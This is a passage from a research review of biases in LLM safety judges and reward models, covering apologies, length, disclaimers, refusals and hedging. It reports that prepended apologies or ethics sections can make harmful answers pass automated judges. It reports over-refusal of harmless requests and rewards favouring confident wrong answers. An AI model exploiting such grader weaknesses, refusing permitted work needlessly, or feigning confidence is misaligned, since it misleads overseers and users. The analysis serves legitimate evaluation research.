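The results for length contradict the common claim that judges prefer longer answers. Command R rewrote each answer to be wordier, with instructions to keep the meaning and add no information. Most of the judges that showed a preference favored the shorter version, GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral most strongly, and no judge favored the longer one by more than 8 points. In the second test, longer wording changed win rates by less than 2.5 points for every judge. A model whose safety training only made its answers wordier would therefore not have scored higher on harmlessness with these judges.

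Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant attribute the preference for length in earlier studies partly to the extra content in longer answers, and the audits of natural answers also suggest this. However, three details make their own result less general than it looks.

The prompt may have made the judges react less strongly to length. It gave them two worked examples, and in one of them the second answer is a longer rewording of the first, with 61 words against 37. The prompt gives "Tie" as the correct verdict. This showed the judges that extra wording doesn't matter for safety, but neither example included an apology.

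The rewriting may also have changed how harmful some answers were. In the chemtrail example, "The evidence is clear" became "The evidence is irrefutable". A judge that rates the second version as worse misinformation is arguably right, so the preference against longer answers may be partly justified. The researchers read samples of the rewritten answers to check them, but did not measure changes in harmfulness.

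Command R was one of only two judges that preferred the longer version by 8 points. It had lengthened the answers itself, so it may simply have favoured its own writing.

### Apologies as a shortcut

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant think judges associate apologies with safety. Chatbots often apologise when they refuse an unsafe request, so apologies and safe answers tend to occur together in the data. A judge that has learned this pattern can take an apology as a sign of safety without checking what comes after it.

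This explanation is plausible, but association alone should have helped other phrases too. Chatbots often end a refusal by offering to help with something else, yet adding such an offer moved win rates by no more than 2 points. Safe answers about misinformation often cite sources, yet adding a fake source either had little effect or made the answer look less safe. The apology may work differently because it states a refusal outright, which an offer of help or a citation does not. Since the added sentence contains both "I'm sorry" and "I cannot respond", the experiment can't show whether the regret or the claimed refusal misled the judges.

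The study concludes that LLM judges rely on statistical correlations and do not truly understand safety, but its second test suggests a milder conclusion. A judge that looked only for apologies would have shifted the win rates by much more than 15 points, so most of these judges must have given the rest of the answer considerable weight.

### Agreement with people can hide the fault

Comparing a judge's verdicts with human ones may not reveal that the judge relies on apologies if the safer answers also tend to contain them. Suppose a test set has 100 pairs of answers. In 80 of them, only the safer answer opens with an apology, and in the other 20 neither does. A judge that looks only for apologies gets the first 80 right and, by guessing, about 10 of the rest, so it agrees with the human verdicts about 90% of the time. If a developer then trains a chatbot to apologise before every answer,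 the same judge will prefer that chatbot to one that doesn't apologise, even when its answers are less safe.

In the actual data, the judges' agreement with people ranged from 62% to 71%, and the judges that agreed most with people were not the hardest to mislead. Llama 3 70B had 71% agreement, the highest of any single judge, but a net preference of 66 points for apologetic copies. Command R Plus, which the apology barely affected, had among the lowest agreement, at 62%.

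These agreement figures may be somewhat too low for all the judges. When two answers were equally safe, the instructions encouraged people to choose the higher-quality one, while the judges had to declare a tie. But this difference doesn't explain why the most robust judge scored so poorly.

### A harmful answer with an ethics section

The apology tests used answers that researchers had altered. Chatbots also give similar answers in ordinary use, when they warn the user and then help anyway.

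*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, January 2026) reports the results of tests that government AI safety institutes and offices from several countries ran on two chatbots in ten languages about a year earlier. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people who knew the language then reviewed it. The most common reason the judge and the reviewers disagreed was that an answer began with a warning and then gave harmful content. The judge often accepted such answers.

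In one case, a user asked in Telugu, a language of southern India, how to run an advertising campaign with a deepfake of a brand's spokesperson without permission. One of the chatbots replied in English with a step-by-step procedure and a short section on ethics at the end. The judge found the answer acceptable and gave the ethics discussion as its reason. That may not be the real cause of the verdict, and nobody tested the same answer without the ethics section. Still, we would expect this kind of mistake from the results of the apology experiment.

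The Japanese results suggest how often a judge can miss harmful answers. Reviewers rated 111 of 800 answers to one set of prompts as unacceptable. The judge accepted 59 of these, more than half, and never rejected an answer that the reviewers accepted. These figures cover all kinds of mistakes, so they don't show how many of the 59 answers contained a warning. The reviewers could see the judge's verdict before giving their own, which may have made them agree with it more often.

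Human annotators can also reward warnings, especially when their instructions tell them to. The annotator for Cantonese reported that, under the guidelines, an answer explaining how to make fake videos of a public figure counted as acceptable because it included a disclaimer. Another answer gave no harmful steps but counted as unacceptable because it did not mention an ethical problem. A judge trained on such labels would learn to reward disclaimers even if it had no bias toward them before training.

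### Juries and stricter instructions

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also tried juries, in which several judges vote and the majority decides. They tested one jury of the larger models, one of the smaller models and one of just Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. They chose these three for their robustness or agreement with people, and because some of their biases pointed in opposite directions. For example, Llama favoured the first answer and Claude the second.

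The three-member jury was much less sensitive to added wording than most individual judges, and its agreement with people was 70%, almost as high as the best single judge's. However, apologies and answer order still affected it. The effect of apologies is not surprising, because Claude and Llama both favored them and two votes make a majority. If Command R Plus always declared a tie, and Claude and Llama independently chose the apologetic copy in 46% and 66% of pairs, they would both choose it and outvote Command R Plus in about 30% of pairs (0.46 × 0.66). A jury cancels a bias only if its members have opposite biases, and Command R was the only judge that clearly penalized apologies.

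The benefit may also be smaller on new data, because the researchers picked the jury after seeing how each judge did in these tests and then evaluated the jury with the same tests.

A stricter grading prompt is another option, and it helped in *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026). Added commentary barely affected most of the eight safety judges in that study, but it did affect a few.

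Instructions seem to have less influence when they change what counts as unsafe. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), Alloula, Licini and colleagues, including Goldfarb-Tarrant, tested 13 judges, including newer ones such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The judges mainly classified users' requests, not chatbots' answers, as safe or unsafe. Under one altered definition, any mention of a sensitive topic was unsafe, so the judges should have marked a question about where to find support for self-harm as unsafe. For requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the judges should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts under the altered definitions, but they changed only about 5%.

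The judges could follow the definitions better than this suggests. When the researchers replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with categories 1 and 2 and removed all mention of safety, the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts. Training seems to have given them a fixed concept of safety that the prompt can only partly override.

Agreement with people can mislead for a second reason. The judges were about as accurate without a definition as with the standard one, because the standard definition matched what they had already learned. A high score on such a test therefore doesn't show that a judge followed its instructions.

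### Judges disagree about what "safe" means

"Safer" can refer to several qualities, such as refusing, giving a warning or leaving out dangerous details. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked about such qualities separately. Six judges saw one answer at a time and gave a yes-or-no verdict on each of six criteria. Some answers responded to requests for regulated advice, such as financial advice, or for automated decisions about people, and others to requests involving violence, crime and similar harms.

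The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The table shows the results for English.

| Criterion | Advice and automated decisions | Violence, crime and similar harms |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.40 | 0.90 |
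| Helpfulness | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| Safety | −0.04 | 0.60 |
| Explanation | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Warnings | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| Cultural sensitivity | 0.19 | 0.03 |

For advice and automated decisions, the judges agreed on safety in 74% of comparisons, slightly less than the roughly 75% expected by chance (alpha = −0.04). Chance agreement was this high because most of the judges called nearly every answer safe. The main exception was Claude Haiku 4.5, which called most of the answers unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give this kind of advice at all. For violence and crime, the judges agreed on safety in 92% of comparisons, compared with about 80% expected by chance.

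The choice of judge can therefore matter more for financial advice than for obviously dangerous requests. Vishnubhotla and colleagues point out that adding more judges does not necessarily help, because a jury of judges with different standards for safety can be as inconsistent as a single judge. The study had no human labels, so it can't show which judge was right.

The low figure for warnings is more surprising, since whether an answer includes one should be clear from its text. When the researchers read a sample of verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Flash, they found that the judge was better at recognising good content than at noticing what was missing. In one case, it accepted an English answer that had no warning but rejected the Hindi translation for lacking one.

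## Refusals and disclaimers as graded by users and by models

The judges in the apology experiments had to pick the safer answer. When a judge picks the better answer overall, a refusal can count against a chatbot for giving no help or in its favour for avoiding harm. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, compared how users and LLM judges rate refusals and disclaimers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 70B judged 49,938 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena that users had already voted on. Both judges were much more lenient than users toward refusals on ethical grounds. They were not clearly more lenient toward disclaimers, which matter more for the claim that judges reward caveated answers.

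Each pair of responses answers a single message. Pasch left out longer conversations, about 13% of the data, partly because users might use later messages to try to get around a refusal.

### Sorting the answers

The classification depends on whether the chatbot attempts the task and whether its reason for holding back is ethical or technical. An earlier paper on the same votes, Pasch's *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (2025), describes the categories and the program that assigned them.

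| Category | Example | Share of hand-labelled answers | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | Names Paris as the capital of France | 40.6% | 87.2% |
| Ethical refusal | Declines to explain how to hack a computer | 17.0% | 2.7% |
| Technical refusal | Gives no gold price because it has no live data | 17.8% | 3.2% |
| Ethical disclaimer | Discourages gambling, then supplies a betting formula | 2.9% | 1.2% |
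| Technical disclaimer | Can't be sure of a football team's line-up, but suggests one | 21.7% | 5.7% |

An answer that declines the request but offers something else counts as a refusal. If a chatbot gives both ethical and technical reasons for refusing, the refusal counts as ethical.

Some answers are still hard to classify. The disclaimer in the ibuprofen example ("I am not a doctor, so please check with a pharmacist") could be ethical or technical, because it mentions both a limitation and a precaution. The football example is also a hedge, because it lowers the stated certainty of the prediction. Results for technical disclaimers therefore mix warnings with hedges, so ethical disclaimers are a better test of whether a warning helps.

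To build the classifier, Pasch searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "as an AI model", found about 6,700 pairs, and labelled 3,500 answers from them by hand. Pasch used these labels to train RoBERTa, a small language model often used to classify text. A fifth of the labelled answers were held out from training, and RoBERTa classified 88% of them correctly. Labelling every answer as normal would have been correct about 41% of the time.

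That accuracy is weak evidence about ethical disclaimers, however, because the hand-labelled set contained only about 100 of them, so the test must have included roughly 20. Disclaimers also seem harder to recognise than refusals. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026), three LLM judges agreed almost perfectly on which outputs were refusals (a kappa of about 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement) but less well on which contained disclaimers (0.75 to 0.80). Pasch's results will make disclaimers look less popular than they are if the classifier mistook some refusals for ethical disclaimers, and will understate the effect of a disclaimer if it mistook normal answers for them.

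### Ethical refusals did better with judges than with users

The table shows how users voted on each kind of answer.

| Category | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Technical disclaimer | 30% | 39% | 31% |

The 2,655 ethical refusals in the data won 8% of their comparisons when users judged them, 31% when GPT-4o did and 27% when Llama did.

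Users penalised ethical refusals more than technical ones, while both judges penalised technical refusals more. GPT-4o treated technical refusals about as users did, and Llama was stricter, so the judges were not more tolerant of unanswered questions in general. Pasch calls this pattern "moderation bias", a systematic tendency of LLM judges to reward refusals more than human users do.

The judges penalized refusals less than users did, but they too preferred normal answers. A chatbot that started refusing more requests would still lose comparisons with GPT-4o as judge, though fewer than with users. The effect on a whole leaderboard would be small for a typical chatbot. Only 2.7% of answers were ethical refusals, so a 23-point difference on those answers changes the overall win rate by about 0.6 points (0.027 × 23).

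Users' 8% win rate for ethical refusals counts ties as failures to win. Users declared a tie in 41% of the comparisons involving an ethical refusal, perhaps often because both chatbots had refused. If a tie counts as half a win, ethical refusals score 28.5% with users (8 + 41/2), which is close to the judges' raw figures. The judges' scores would also rise, by half the share of comparisons they declared ties, so raw win rates can make a judge that seldom declares ties look more favorable to refusals than it is.

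Ties can't explain the whole gap, though. In Pasch's regressions, which compare each category with normal answers, the increase in the chance of losing from an ethical refusal was also smaller with either judge than with users. A judge that only turned ties into wins and losses would not show that pattern.

### Disclaimers lowered the chance of winning with all three

Pasch's earlier paper shows that users chose answers with ethical disclaimers over normal answers only 27% of the time. Ethical disclaimers won 38% of comparisons overall, slightly more than the 36% for normal answers, mostly because of the responses they were compared with. A request that leads one chatbot to add a warning may lead another to refuse, and almost anything beats a refusal in Arena. Technical disclaimers won 30% of comparisons overall and 25% against normal answers.

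Suppose a chatbot adds a warning to ten answers, and each is compared with a rival chatbot's response. Four are compared with refusals and win three times, and six are compared with normal answers and win once. The chatbot's overall win rate is 40%, although it did badly when the rival answered the question.

A regression can correct for this by including the category of the rival answer. The one in the earlier paper does so, and it also takes account of which chatbots wrote the answers, how long both were and how closely they matched the wording of the request. The regression table in the 2025 comparison of users and judges gives these estimates for an ethical disclaimer and for length:

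| Grader | Effect of an ethical disclaimer on the chance of winning | Length coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Users | −6.3 points | 0.108 |
| GPT-4o | −4.9 points | 0.058 |
| Llama 3 70B | −10.6 points | 0.135 |

GPT-4o was slightly more lenient toward ethical disclaimers than users were, and Llama was harsher, but neither difference is large given the uncertainty. A table in the earlier paper puts the effect of ethical disclaimers on user votes at −7.3 points, with a standard error of 1.9 points, so the true figure could easily be anywhere from about −3.6 to −11. The same table puts the effect of technical disclaimers at −9.0 points. The paper's text gives reductions of 6.6 to 9.8 points for users across the two kinds of disclaimer. Both sets of figures place users between GPT-4o and Llama on ethical disclaimers. Pasch concludes that the judges' leniency does not extend to disclaimers.

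This is the most direct evidence so far against the claim that judges reward caveats in ordinary conversations. If GPT-4o or Llama counted warnings in an answer's favor, the coefficient should be positive, or at least much closer to zero than it is for users. But the result concerns overall preference. A judge asked only about harmlessness might still reward the same warning, as a judge grading health answers does when a physician's rubric calls for one.

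### What controlling for length does to a disclaimer

The regression compares an answer that has a disclaimer with an equally long answer that has none, but a disclaimer normally makes an answer longer. At equal length, the disclaimer takes the place of words that could have answered the question, so part of the penalty may reflect that missing content and not a dislike of disclaimers.

A developer who trains a chatbot to add warnings doesn't usually shorten the rest of the answer, so the answer gets both the penalty for the disclaimer and any benefit from the extra length. If the coefficients are per standard deviation of length, as in the earlier paper, the two effects would cancel out for users when the disclaimer lengthened the answer by about 0.6 standard deviations (0.063 / 0.108, or 0.066 / 0.108 with the figure in the paper's text). The break-even point is 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.79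 for Llama. A one-sentence warning probably adds far less than that to a typical chatbot answer, so on these estimates it would lower the chance of winning with all three graders, though a long ethical preamble might add enough length to offset the penalty.

That calculation is generous, because it treats the words of a warning as if they were worth as much as any others.

The coefficients also show that GPT-4o responded to length about half as strongly as users did, while Llama responded about 25% more strongly. All three graded the same answers, so the useful content in the longer ones was the same for each. Model judges therefore don't all favour length more than people do. The ordering resembles that of the April audit, in which a later Llama model favoured padded answers and GPT-4o did not.

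The comparison with Llama is less certain than it looks. A grader who declares many ties declares fewer wins, which can make any feature's effect on the chance of winning look smaller. If Llama declared fewer ties than users did, that may account for some of the difference between 0.135 and 0.108. Fewer ties should also have raised GPT-4o's figure, which makes its low value more convincing.

### A bias, or concern for people outside the conversation?

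Calling the judges' leniency toward ethical refusals a bias assumes that users rate these refusals correctly. Users know what they wanted, but they have little reason to consider anyone else the answer might affect. Someone who asks for a defamatory post about a neighbour will find a refusal useless, though the neighbour would prefer it. Pasch leaves the question open, noting that refusals can protect vulnerable people and that the judges' ratings may simply reflect the aims of safety training.

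There is good evidence that Arena voters neglect safety. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, used a method that finds recurring differences between answers without a preset list of features. In Arena, refusing the request had the strongest negative effect of any feature, lowering the predicted win rate by 31 points with length held constant. The clearest examples were correct refusals of toxic requests, and the rival answer often contained unsafe material. Reversing the votes on 1,000 such pairs before training a scoring model raised the model's accuracy on a safety test from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, and hardly changed its other scores.

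*EvalTree* (2025) looked at Arena pairs in which an automatic filter flagged only one answer as toxic. Voters chose the toxic answer in 51% of these pairs and the other answer in 28%, and the rest were ties. These votes would be hard to defend as the standard for when a chatbot should refuse, although some toxic answers may harm nobody, such as a crude insult that the user asked for.

Users' dislike of refusals may be a poor guide for grading even when no third party is involved. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants were more satisfied with made-up answers than with refusals. Explaining the reason for a refusal raised satisfaction with it, but a judge that copied these ratings exactly would still favour a made-up answer over an honest refusal.

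The case for calling it a bias depends mainly on what chatbots were refusing. According to Pasch's earlier paper, OpenAI's moderation filter left 70% of the requests that led to ethical refusals unflagged. Many were harmless or ambiguous, such as jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Users also took some account of the risk, since refusals won 11% of the time on flagged requests and 7% on the others. The 70% figure probably overestimates the share of needless refusals because, as *EvalTree* points out, the filter misses some unsafe requests. But if even half of the refusals were needless, concern for third parties can't justify all the credit judges gave to refusals.

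An experiment in *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) supports parts of both readings. In it, 480 people read requests and imagined having a harmless or malicious motive for them, such as collecting classic jokes for a book or looking for jokes to offend someone. Participants rated full answers above every kind of refusal, whatever the motive. GPT-4o and five reward models, which are scoring models used in training, then graded the same kinds of answer. When the motive was malicious, most of these models switched from favouring full answers to favouring refusals. A grader concerned about other people should make that switch. The participants were only playing a role, so their ratings may not show how real wrongdoers would rate answers.

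Of all the ways to hold back, users most liked answers that gave general information but nothing specific enough to act on, without announcing a refusal. The same graders often ranked these answers last, and several ranked a flat refusal first when the motive was malicious. This preference is less defensible, because both kinds of answer keep the dangerous details from the user. A grader that prefers the flat refusal may be responding to the explicit "no", much as safety judges respond to an apology at the start of an answer.

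Whether the extra credit is a mistake also depends on the criterion. A harmlessness judge should prefer a refusal over dangerous instructions, but a helpfulness judge should not give a refusal points for being safe. Pasch's judges gave a single overall verdict, and there is no agreed way to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness in one. The most useful next test would separate the judges' verdicts on dangerous requests from those on harmless ones. Leniency toward refusals would look like sound judgment if it appeared only on dangerous requests, but automatic if it were equally strong on both.

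If the judges' leniency toward refusals is a reflex, it could spread through training. Pasch warns of a feedback loop in which developers train chatbots on LLM judges' verdicts, the chatbots refuse more often, and other LLM judges approve of the result. The leniency found here would not be enough to cause this loop, because a judge that still prefers a normal answer to a refusal does not reward a chatbot for refusing when it could answer acceptably.

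### Older models, one website and no controlled change

The answers and both judges date from 2024 or earlier. Chatbots and judges have changed a great deal since, and the 2026 judges that penalised padding may also treat refusals differently. Users' reactions to refusals varied even among early versions of GPT-4. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, estimates that a refusal made users of the March 2023 version 17.4 points less likely to send another message, and users of the January 2024 version 9.8 points less likely.

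Arena's users are also unusual. By January 2024 the site had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people, and 77% of the conversations were in English, according to *Chatbot Arena*. These users chose to spend time comparing chatbots, and some came to test the chatbots' limits. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) found that Arena votes, unlike those in other collections of human feedback, did not actively encourage less harmful answers or ethical considerations. But in Anthropic's early data, Movva and colleagues found that complying with a violent or illegal request lowered an answer's predicted win rate by 14 points. Anthropic had asked its workers about harm directly, so the instructions may explain this result as much as the people do. The gap between people and judges might have been much smaller if those workers had been the human standard.

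Finally, nobody tested whether changing the answers would change the verdicts. Kireyev points out that Pasch's analysis of votes makes no causal adjustment, and shows how much this can matter by comparing cases in which the same model refused and answered almost identical requests. Users of Koala-13B, a small chatbot, were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal, but the adjusted difference was only 3 points. Most of the raw gap arose because refusals were concentrated among risky requests, and users who made such requests tended to leave early anyway.

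Arena is less exposed to that problem because both answers in a pair respond to the same request from the same user. But an answer with a disclaimer may also be vaguer than the other answer, or come from a chatbot that is more cautious in general, and the regression can only partly control for these differences. A cleaner test would be to add a relevant disclaimer to one answer, leave everything else unchanged, and have both people and model judges vote again.

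## Hedged factual answers, which judges tend to mark down

Pasch's study of Arena data could not isolate the effect of hedges such as "I think" or "probably", because it counted some of them as technical disclaimers. Factual questions allow a cleaner test, because researchers can add a hedge to an answer they know is right and check whether a judge still accepts it. In these experiments, hedging usually hurt an answer or made no difference.

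### Why models should express uncertainty

In linguistics, an "epistemic marker" is wording that shows how sure a speaker is. Hedges are one kind, and confidence markers, such as "I am certain" or "undoubtedly", are the opposite kind. Askell and colleagues advise that an assistant should express as much uncertainty as it has. This advice is easy to justify, because users otherwise can't tell which answers to check.

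Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, showed people trivia questions with only the opening words of a chatbot's answer, such as "I think it's...". Participants chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. Nearly 90% relied on the answer after a confident opening, and nearly 90% did so after a plain one such as "The answer is (A)". After a hedge, about 90% chose to look it up. Readers therefore treat a plain statement as a confident one, so if a model never hedges, its right and wrong answers sound equally confident.

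In a second experiment, participants saw whole answers and learned after each of 50 questions whether they had chosen well. When the chatbot hedged only its wrong answers, they made the right choice 97% of the time. When it gave a few wrong answers confidently, they relied on those answers 73% of the time.

### EMBER's test of single answers

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested how judges react to hedges and confidence markers. Its benchmark, EMBER, has 2,000 answers to factual questions and 823 pairs of answers to instructions. GPT-4o added the hedges or confidence markers without changing the content, and people checked the results.

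For each factual question, the judge saw the question, a reference answer and one chatbot's answer, and had to reply "Yes" or "No" to whether the chatbot's answer was correct. The table shows the percentage of GPT-4's answers that the judge accepted. There were 1,000 answers, of which 844 were correct.

| Judge | Correct, plain | Correct, confidence marker | Correct, hedged | Wrong, plain | Wrong, hedged |
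|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0 | 90.1 | 47.8 | 53.2 | 12.8 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 91.2 | 73.7 | 17.9 | 11.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6 | 77.9 | 77.4 | 14.7 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.7 | 91.4 | 88.5 | 13.5 | 11.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8 | 94.4 | 91.8 | 32.1 | 23.8 |

All five judges accepted fewer correct answers when the answers were hedged. The paper describes GPT-4 Turbo as an exception that favored epistemic markers, but that judge's figures for correct and wrong answers seem to be swapped in the main results table. The appendix's separate results for the two sets of questions imply that GPT-4 Turbo's acceptance rate for correct answers fell from 91.7% to 88.5% with hedging, as shown here.

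Lee and colleagues conclude that more capable judges are more robust. The two Llama models fit this pattern, but GPT-4o lost 19 points while GPT-4 Turbo lost only about 3.

Hedges also made the judges reject more wrong answers, so the judges became stricter in general. Llama 3 8B still separated correct answers from wrong ones almost as well. It accepted correct answers 41.8 points more often than wrong ones when neither had hedges, and 35.0 points more often when both did.

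Some of the hedges may have justified this. Lee and colleagues took the 20 most common hedges from *Relying on the Unreliable* and used each about as often as chatbots do. The list includes "I cannot provide a definitive answer", "I don't know" and "Seems unlikely", which together make up about a fifth of the hedges. A judge could read the first two as declining to answer and the third as doubting the answer that follows. "I think" and "probably", the hedges in the ibuprofen example, are milder and are not on the list.

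### Hedges in pairs of answers

For each of the 823 instructions, each judge saw one correct and one wrong answer, in both orders, and had to choose the correct one. The judges had no reference answer and could not declare a tie. The figures are the percentage of the time each judge chose correctly.

| Judge | Neither hedged | Only the correct answer hedged | Only the wrong answer hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
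| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 46.8 | 94.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77.3 | 58.0 | 90.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 88.5 | 72.0 | 95.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 92.9 | 86.3 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.3 | 88.3 | 96.2 |

Hedging the correct answer lowered every judge's accuracy, by 30 points for Llama 3 8B and 5 points for GPT-4o. Confidence markers did not help an answer. Llama 3 8B chose the hedged correct answer 46.8% of the time when the wrong answer was plain, but 52.2% of the time when the wrong answer had a marker such as "I am certain". The judges generally favored plain statements over confident ones, and confident ones over hedged ones.

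Lee and colleagues also tested whether hedging could make a better model lose. Llama 3 70B compared answers from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and this time both, one or neither could be correct. GPT-4o won 58.6% of the comparisons. When the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers only, it won 22.8%, so more than a third of the verdicts switched to the weaker model.

This is an extreme case, since few chatbots hedge every answer. But if the loss were proportional to the share of answers hedged, GPT-4o would have lost its lead by hedging about a quarter of its answers at random (8.6 / 35.8 = 24%). The effect was twice as large as the 16.5 points that the same judge lost in the earlier test, probably because many pairs now had two acceptable answers, so the judge's choice could depend on the hedge.

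Prompting Llama 3 70B to reason step by step before choosing between two answers reduced the loss caused by a hedge on the correct one from 16.5 points to 7.7. Warning it that epistemic markers may be deceptive reduced the loss to 14.2. But on single factual answers, the loss grew from 3.0 points to 13.6 with step-by-step reasoning and to 4.3 with the warning. The paper's statement that both methods make judges more robust is therefore true only of paired comparisons.

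### Human reactions depend on the task

Nine people graded 100 of the factual answers, three for each version. Their verdicts were correct 87.3% of the time for both plain and confident answers, and 87.0% of the time for hedged ones. Lee and colleagues conclude that people, unlike LLM judges, grade the content and ignore the markers.

But the participants could do that easily, because they were told to check whether each answer matched a reference. People who choose the text they prefer seem to penalise hedges. *Relying on the Unreliable* examined collections of such choices, including Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and found hedges in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. In direct comparisons, people chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. Some of this penalty may be deserved, because a model that hedges is presumably wrong more often than one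 that doesn't.

A reward model trained on these choices reacted much more strongly. It gave plain openings an average score of 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. The order was the same as in EMBER, although the reward model scored only phrases such as "I think it's", with no answer after them.

### A penalty that vanished in a larger test

Datta and Baitalik (2026), in *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, tried to extend EMBER's finding to other languages but ended up making a narrower claim. Their benchmark, PolyJudge-Uncertain, has 320 short factual questions, each in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English). Each question has a correct and a wrong answer, and each answer has a plain and a hedged version, for a total of 5,120 items. The only judge was GPT-4o mini, which was always given a reference answer.

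In a pilot with five questions, the judge accepted 19 of 20 correct plain answers (95%) but only 12 of 20 correct hedged ones (60%). The researchers read the errors and found that some of the hedged sentences were unnatural or ambiguous, especially in Hindi, so the judge could have misunderstood them. They rewrote the sentence templates, added automatic checks and ran the full test.

The penalty disappeared when GPT-4o mini judged one answer at a time. It accepted 99.84% of the correct plain answers and 99.92% of the correct hedged ones. It made ten errors in 5,120 verdicts, seven of them on a question for which the benchmark counted "Luna" as a wrong answer for "Moon".

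The templates may not explain the whole change, because the full test also had 64 times as many questions. The result also doesn't refute EMBER, because Datta and Baitalik used mild hedges such as "I think" and "probably", and their questions were so easy to grade that there were few borderline cases in which a hedge could change the verdict. But their pilot shows that an awkwardly worded hedge can make a judge seem biased against uncertainty, and "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but..." may have had a similar effect in EMBER. Separate results for each of EMBER's hedges would help show whether it did.

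When the same judge compared two answers, the preference for plain wording was almost total.

| Pair | Plain answer won | Hedged answer won | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
| Hedged answer correct, plain answer wrong | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

The plain answer won nearly every time when both were correct, but a wrong plain answer beat a correct hedged one in only two of 1,280 comparisons. Datta and Baitalik therefore describe confident wording as a tie-breaker. In EMBER, though, hedging a correct answer did sometimes make a wrong one win, perhaps because those judges compared the pairs without a reference answer and had to work out which answer was right.

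### How comparison magnifies a small preference

Suppose a judge's underlying ratings are 9.2 out of 10 for a plain answer and 9.0 for a hedged version of it. If the judge grades each answer separately in whole numbers, both get a 9. If it only marks each answer correct or incorrect, it marks both correct. But if it compares the two directly, the plain answer wins every time, even though the ratings are almost the same.

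Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Comparative Trap* that comparing answers side by side draws a judge's attention to the most obvious difference, such as fluency, even when the less fluent answer is better. They tested this with 319 pairs in which one answer looked better but did not follow the instruction. GPT-4o mini, the judge in Datta and Baitalik's study, picked the right answer 78% of the time when it scored the answers separately and 68% of the time when it compared them.

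In 64 of 100 cases where a pairwise judge chose the wrong answer, its explanation correctly described that answer's weakness. Jeong and colleagues therefore had the judge analyse each answer separately before comparing them, which brought GPT-4o mini back up to 78%. On ordinary MT-Bench pairs, however, direct comparison agreed with human judgments more often than separate scoring did (67% against 62%).

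Datta and Baitalik's judge could declare a tie, and did so 1,134 times when both answers were wrong, so the lack of a tie option can't explain their result. The judge may have treated certainty as part of being correct, in which case a plain right answer would match the reference slightly better than a hedged one.

Hedging can still lower an answer's score when each answer is graded separately. Reward models score one answer at a time, but on a scale fine enough to show small differences. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on maths and general knowledge. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy in scoring it above a wrong one by 22.6% on average. The penalty may therefore have disappeared in Datta and Baitalik's test as much because the verdict was yes or no as because the judge saw one answer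 at a time.

### When the plain answer should win

A preference for plain wording is not always a mistake. Fein and colleagues argue that a model able to recognise the right answer should rank the four possibilities like this:

plain and correct ≥ hedged and correct ≥ hedged and wrong ≥ plain and wrong

A user can act at once on a correct answer that has no hedge, so the plain answer deserves at least as high a mark as the hedged one. GPT-4o mini's 1,276 choices are therefore acceptable as judgments of overall quality. But the judge was asked to assess correctness, and the choices are harder to defend on that basis because the two answers were equally correct.

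Graders clearly go wrong at the last step in the ranking. A hedged wrong answer at least warns the reader, but all five reward models preferred the plain wrong answer. GPT-4o mini called most pairs of wrong answers a tie, but in the rest it preferred the plain answer by 116 to 30. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found a related bias in reward models, which favoured answers with a high confidence score attached.

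This matters for training because a model that doesn't know the answer will get a higher reward for guessing confidently than for admitting doubt. Consistent with this, *Relying on the Unreliable* found that models trained on human preferences used more confidence markers than hedges, while earlier versions did the opposite.

The reward models' bias was fairly easy to reduce. Fein and colleagues found the pattern in each model's internal activity that separates hedged from plain wording, and removed it. The models then scored hedged wrong answers higher but still preferred plain answers when they could identify the right answer. Their average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%.

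### Advice and open-ended requests

Plain wording has an advantage on short factual questions. If the judge's reference answer is "Neil Young", then "Neil Young" matches it exactly, and a hedge only adds doubt about a correct answer. Datta and Baitalik make this point themselves and don't claim a general bias against hedging.

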